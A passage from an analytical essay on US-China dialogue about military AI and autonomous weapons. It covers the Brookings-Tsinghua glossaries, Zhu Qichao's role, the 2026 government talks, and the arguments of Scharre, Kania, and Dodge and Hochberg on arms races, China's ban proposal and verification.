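No source traces the dialogue to Zhu's article. At the event recorded in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, recalled that Brookings had suggested the dialogue after a session on AI at a forum in July 2019. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up on the American side, said the organisers were worried about talk of an arms race in both capitals. They feared that two powers building up AI without a channel of communication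 might misread each other and end up in a conflict neither wanted. Meserole also hoped that rules would spread from the two leading powers to other countries, as he thought had happened with nuclear non-proliferation.

According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the experts agreed that the use of AI-enabled weapons should respect the law of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that such weapons need appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed this principle in Lima in November 2024. The order of events suggests the dialogue may have helped, but the two governments could have reached the same position without it. Xiao said tension between the two countries had limited the dialogue's progress.

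The dialogue's main public product is a pair of glossaries, one by each side. According to an interim report from Tsinghua CISS (2024), the Chinese side proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they arrived at a joint interpretation of 25. The glossaries give each side's definitions separately so that readers can see where they differ. The first versions appeared on 30 August 2024. The American experts added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The additions include "unintentional escalation" and "loss of control".

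The definitions of an autonomous weapon show how far apart the two sides are. The American experts use the one in the Pentagon's directive, which includes weapons that a human can override. The Chinese experts follow a paper that their government submitted to the CCW talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable ones, for states to regulate, and unacceptable ones, for states to ban. In the Chinese version of the glossary, an unacceptable weapon has at least five features:

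- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, place or target.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities that people did not expect.

A weapon that its operators can switch off therefore falls outside the proposed ban, even if it chooses its own targets. Such a weapon would still count as autonomous under the American definition.

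### Zhu's part in the dialogue

Zhu Qichao helped write the Chinese glossary. The English edition from Tsinghua CISS lists him third among the working group's 14 members, with a post at NUDT. The Chinese edition gives him the same think-tank post as the 2025 author note. Another member, Xie Haibin, is also an NUDT professor.

It is unconfirmed whether Zhu attended any of the dialogue's meetings. The team list in the 2024 interim report from Tsinghua CISS does not include Zhu Qichao, but a few members prefer not to be identified. The list does include Zhu Rongsheng, a Tsinghua researcher who wrote an article with Xiao that spring (Xiao and Zhu Rongsheng 2024, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*). References to "Zhu" in connection with the dialogue may therefore mean either of them.

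The dialogue is only loosely "unofficial", since Zhu, who had a role in the glossary, works for a university that belongs to the PLA. This could be an advantage, because ideas from the dialogue can reach the armed forces more directly. But American participants can't assume that everyone on the Chinese side speaks as a private scholar.

The five features come from the government's paper, so they don't show what Zhu thinks. The entry on "meaningful human control" is more informative, because the group notes that this is not an official military term and gives its own understanding of it. A human stays in the loop by confirming the attack at critical points, such as when the system verifies a target, when it locks on and just before it strikes. The American entry requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators, but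 not human confirmation of each strike. The Chinese experts, including Zhu, set a stricter, though non-binding, standard on this point.

### Government talks in 2026

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the meeting "shambolic" in *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) because the two sides had not agreed beforehand on what to discuss or achieve. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to open a new government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted future talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

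Hass expected some progress before the presidents were due to meet again in Washington in September. Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the dialogue had still not begun on 3 September. She said Beijing had not published a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape much of the discussion. She also warned that new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting could damage it.

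Xiao thinks the best place to start these talks is misuse by non-state actors, such as criminals who use AI for cyberattacks. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua CISS, advises both governments to build on principles they already share and not to rush into detailed military talks. Neither puts autonomous weapons first, so the early agenda may look more like Zhu's second proposal of 2017, on terrorism and crime, than his third, on weapons law.

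The 2025 article leaves Zhu's "buffer zones" vague, but a proposal by Qi would give them some content. Qi suggests a channel that the two countries would use only to find out whether a dangerous AI incident is real, faked or spreading. They would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when the incident happened, what it affected and what they have done to contain it, and leave blame for later. In terms of the example above, the channel would help most when both sides want to hold back but might mistake an accident for an attack.

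The CCW remains the forum for weapons law. Its talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have produced no binding rules. The group of governmental experts has worked on elements of a possible agreement but has not settled whether it would be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted a binding one. In 2019 Zhu and Long blamed the slow progress chiefly on the lack of a great military power behind the effort. Two such powers, the United States and Russia, take part in the talks but want something weaker than the law Zhu called for in 2017.

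## How Western analysts answer

The main Western critics of positions Zhu holds do not argue with Zhu by name. Paul Scharre mostly addresses American officials and AI researchers who speak of an arms race. Elsa Kania writes about the PLA and China's diplomats, and the most outspoken opponents of AI arms control write about Beijing's proposals for governing AI in general.

### Is there an arms race?

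Scharre says there is no AI arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he tests the term against a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which requires two or more rivals to raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not for domestic reasons. Military budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race they grow by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%.

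Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet some of Wallace's conditions, since they are roughly comparable in strength and each shapes its defence policy around the other. But AI spending was far too small to drive up their defence budgets. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of its defence budget. Scharre put the share at about 1% in Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024), and again in October 2025 when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

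In that interview he called the rivalry an "adoption competition", won by whoever learns to use the technology well. Habits can matter more than money in such a contest. In one example from the 80,000 Hours transcript, the US Air Force has pilots in flight suits fly its drones from a sort of cockpit on the ground, while the Army lets enlisted soldiers operate nearly the same aircraft with more automation.

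The 1% figure predates April 2026, when the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). That is about 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion it requested in total, and four times the $13.4 billion it had sought for autonomous systems a year earlier. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon team that tests drones and the software to coordinate them, would have risen from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. These sums are not directly comparable with Scharre's, because the new total includes remotely piloted drones even if they contain no AI, and may exclude software that analyses intelligence.

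Congress seems unlikely to pay most of it. The budget relied on $350 billion from a separate package, from which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems in October (Oliverio, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, 2026). A month later the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation*, 2026). The Pentagon had asked for more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion. Scharre's low figure is therefore a better guide to what Congress will fund than to what the Pentagon wants.

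Wallace's test also requires a matching rise in China, but the evidence there is more about activity than spending. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a report listed on CSET's *The AI race* (2026), analyses thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These requests show what the PLA wants to buy, but not how fast its spending is growing or whether an American programme prompted them.

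Kania writes that announcing new American programmes, such as the Third Offset Strategy, "may have triggered a redoubling of Chinese efforts", and advises the Pentagon to consider this before it publicises new work on autonomy. She also finds that Chinese assessments of American intentions and capabilities tend to be exaggerated. If so, announcing a programme can provoke a response even when the programme adds little capability.

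Replicator may be an example. The Pentagon announced the programme in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. By 2025 it was struggling, without a permanent home or steady funding, and late that year the Pentagon dissolved it into the autonomous warfare group (Defense One, 2026). Chinese planners who believed the announcement would have prepared for more drones than the United States could then field. Replicator is also direct evidence that the United States was reacting to China, since China was the programme's stated reason.

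The motive for the newest American project is less clear. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress must approve the new command, but the memo says that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass a law in time. The mission statement names no rival and refers to cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapon did. When officials explained the drone budget in April, they pointed to the fighting in Ukraine, and the Pentagon might have drawn the same lesson from that war even if it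 had no quarrel with China.

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" but still thinks the competition is dangerous, so his objection weakens Zhu's case less than it may seem to. He calls the competition a security dilemma and gives an example from the First World War. Germany developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, and both armies suffered more without gaining a great advantage. Competition over speed could have the same effect. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals let machines decide and the machines were faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre is willing to call this an "arms race in speed", in the looser sense that biologists use for predators and prey.

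Scharre also fears that armies will skimp on testing to avoid falling behind. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow pattern that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. They were under pressure from a funding deadline, so the case shows that haste is dangerous but not that rivalry causes it. Hegseth has since linked the two, saying in remarks quoted by Lawfare that military AI "is going to be a race" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. Belief in a race can therefore weaken safety even if Scharre is right that no race exists.

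A Chinese scholar has reached nearly the same diagnosis. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed ranking the ways military AI might set off a crisis, and the possible responses, so that the two governments would know which to regulate first and where they might agree. Replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) welcomes the idea but says both countries must first escape a security dilemma, a term Xiao takes from the political scientist John Herz, who introduced it in 1950.

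Xiao writes that China's rise and its investment in high technology alarmed Washington, which responded with export controls and restrictions on Chinese companies, and that Beijing saw these as an attempt to contain it. This account is more even-handed than Zhu's charge of American hegemony, though Xiao's evidence, like Zhu's, is mostly about trade and technology, with little about weapons. It also leaves open what either side should do. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming is sometimes the sensible choice even when a rival will arm in response.

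### Are China's calls for restraint credible?

In April 2018 China told the CCW's expert group that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its position paper defined these weapons by five features, which the Chinese experts' glossary later repeated in similar words. Kania argues that the definition leaves out the weapons that most armed forces, including the PLA, are developing.

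A hypothetical drone shows why. A soldier launches it over a battlefield, where it uses a camera to search for enemy soldiers and attacks them without human approval. The soldier can call it back by radio at any time. Its software permits attacks only on armed people within a marked area, and does not change during the flight. Under the Pentagon's directive, the drone is plainly an autonomous weapon. The table applies the Chinese definition to this drone and to a version without a radio, which nobody can recall.

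| Feature in the 2018 definition | Drone that can be recalled | Same drone without a radio |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | No, the soldier can step in | Yes, once it is launched |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate, whatever the conditions, situation or target | No | No |
| Evolves, by learning abilities that exceed human expectations | No | No |

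Kania appears to read the paper as requiring a weapon to have all five features before the ban applies. On that reading, neither drone would be banned, and even a weapon with no off switch could escape the ban if it lacked one of the features.

China would also give up very little by accepting such a ban. Kania observes that no armed forces seem to want a weapon that its operators can't stop. A weapon that attacks regardless of target would already violate the law of war, and one that keeps learning in battle would let the enemy teach it the wrong things. She concludes that Beijing appeared to side with the campaign for a ban while continuing to develop many kinds of autonomous weapons. She links this to "legal warfare", a Chinese military term for using law to constrain an opponent, and accuses China of evading legal limits itself.

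Her notes offer a more innocent explanation, that China's foreign ministry may have had no clear or agreed position because the PLA has sometimes sidelined it on these questions. The definition would then result from confusion between the two institutions rather than a plan to deceive. Its wording is consistent with both explanations.

China's arms exports raise a similar doubt. In October 2019 a Chinese delegation at the United Nations called for a legally binding agreement on fully autonomous lethal weapons, to prevent "automated killing by machines". The next month Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out targeted strikes. Kania thinks Esper probably meant a product of the company Ziyan, and says that nobody could confirm the abilities the company advertised. Whatever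 the drone could do, the advertising suggests that the government had not stopped a company from marketing the kind of weapon its diplomats wanted to outlaw.

By the time Kania wrote, the United States, Russia, Israel and France had offered less than China, having all rejected a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. She also found no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other armed forces to remove humans from decisions. She expected it to keep people in or on the loop in the near term, partly because the technology was not good enough to replace them. The Party also insists on "absolute command" of the army, and leaders who hesitate to delegate to officers may be even less willing to delegate to machines.

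Kania did not expect this to last under all conditions. Chinese military writers discussed meaningful human control less than American ones did, and the PLA had no direct counterpart to the American corps of military lawyers. If a human in the loop became a handicap in combat, the PLA might put speed before safety. Scharre raises the same worry about the US armed forces, so this worry is not a reason to trust China less than the United States.

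China's position has developed since 2018. Under the 2022 paper behind the glossary, the drone that can be recalled would be an acceptable weapon, but China would still have states regulate it. Beijing addressed arms control again in a November 2025 white paper and commented further on human control in March 2026. The practical value of such statements depends on whether they specify when a human must act. Under a general promise of human control, a commander could launch the drone and just watch. The human confirmation described in the Chinese experts' glossary is a stricter requirement.

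Kania's objection therefore applies only partly to Zhu. Zhu called for a law on AI weapons ten months before China presented its definition, and did not tie the proposal to those five features. But a law that adopted them would fit the wording of Zhu's proposal while restraining almost nobody.

### Can arms control work?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the harshest case against arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the article, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They write about agreements on AI as a whole and do not single out autonomous weapons.

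Dodge and Hochberg believe China favours such agreements because it intends to cheat. They expect that American courts and officials would hold the United States to a treaty, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own people ignored it. In the two-player example above, only one player would then be penalised for fielding the weapon. They also think China is behind in advanced AI models and the hardware that runs them, so any rule that slowed everyone down would help it catch up.

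Dodge and Hochberg reject the idea that fear and misunderstanding drive the rivalry. In their view, the two countries want different world orders, and AI is a means of achieving them. This is a deeper disagreement with Xiao than the one about cheating, because reassurance gives a state with expansionist aims no reason to stop arming. They cite Chinese planning for an invasion of Taiwan as evidence of such aims. Even if they are right about Taiwan, China could still want to avoid a war started by a software error.

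They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms agreements. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to enforce it. A treaty on AI would be weaker still, because governments might not even detect violations.

Autonomy is hard to verify because it is in the software. A treaty on missiles or warships can limit their number, and satellites or inspectors can count them. In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre says that planes and tanks are countable, but that nobody can easily tell whether one side's software for coordinating a swarm is better than the other's. A ban on autonomous attack would be even harder to verify, because a forbidden drone may differ from a permitted one only in a setting.

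An inspector could ask to read the drone's program, but the owner would be reluctant to show it because the code would also reveal how to jam or deceive the drone. Even if the inspector read it and found nothing forbidden, a software update could add autonomous attack the next day. A flight test could also miss the forbidden mode, because the owner could switch it off during the test. The most convincing proof might come in battle, if a drone kept choosing new targets after jamming had cut its radio link, but by then it would be too late to prevent its use.

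Dodge and Hochberg add that AI models have many uses. The same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with no visible change for an inspector to find. They disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument. It is a good argument against trying to cap AI in general, but it matters less for rules about particular weapons or conduct, because observers can see that a drone has flown close to a border without reading its software.

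Their alternative is to deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them, and access to American models. They estimate that with proper controls the West could keep its hold on these technologies for up to ten years. But they also describe gaps in the present controls. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers that contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. Compliance with export controls is thus also hard to verify. The controls also do little about simpler weapons such as Harpy, which needs no machine learning.

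Scharre takes a position between Zhu's and theirs. He thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic because armies expect too much benefit from them, but he still wants safeguards that keep humans in control of war. Kania recommends talks between the two armed forces and an exchange of methods for testing AI systems and making them reliable. She also suggests that the two governments jointly limit the spread of autonomous weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups, which both have reason to fear. Xiao proposes that each side name the subjects it will not discuss, stop adding to that list, and cooperate on less sensitive ones, with official channels kept open in a crisis.

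These measures need less verification because neither side has to give up a weapon. If China tests its drones more thoroughly, the United States is less likely to face an accidental attack, whatever China's intentions. A state also has its own reasons to avoid accidents, so it has less to gain by cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg would probably object even to this. They say that some of the knowledge shared under Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread nuclear technology for civilian use, ended up in weapons programmes. Testing methods could spread in the same way, and a more reliable Chinese drone is also a more effective one. The objection applies most strongly to detailed engineering help. A hotline or an agreed way to report accidents would give China almost nothing it could build into a weapon.
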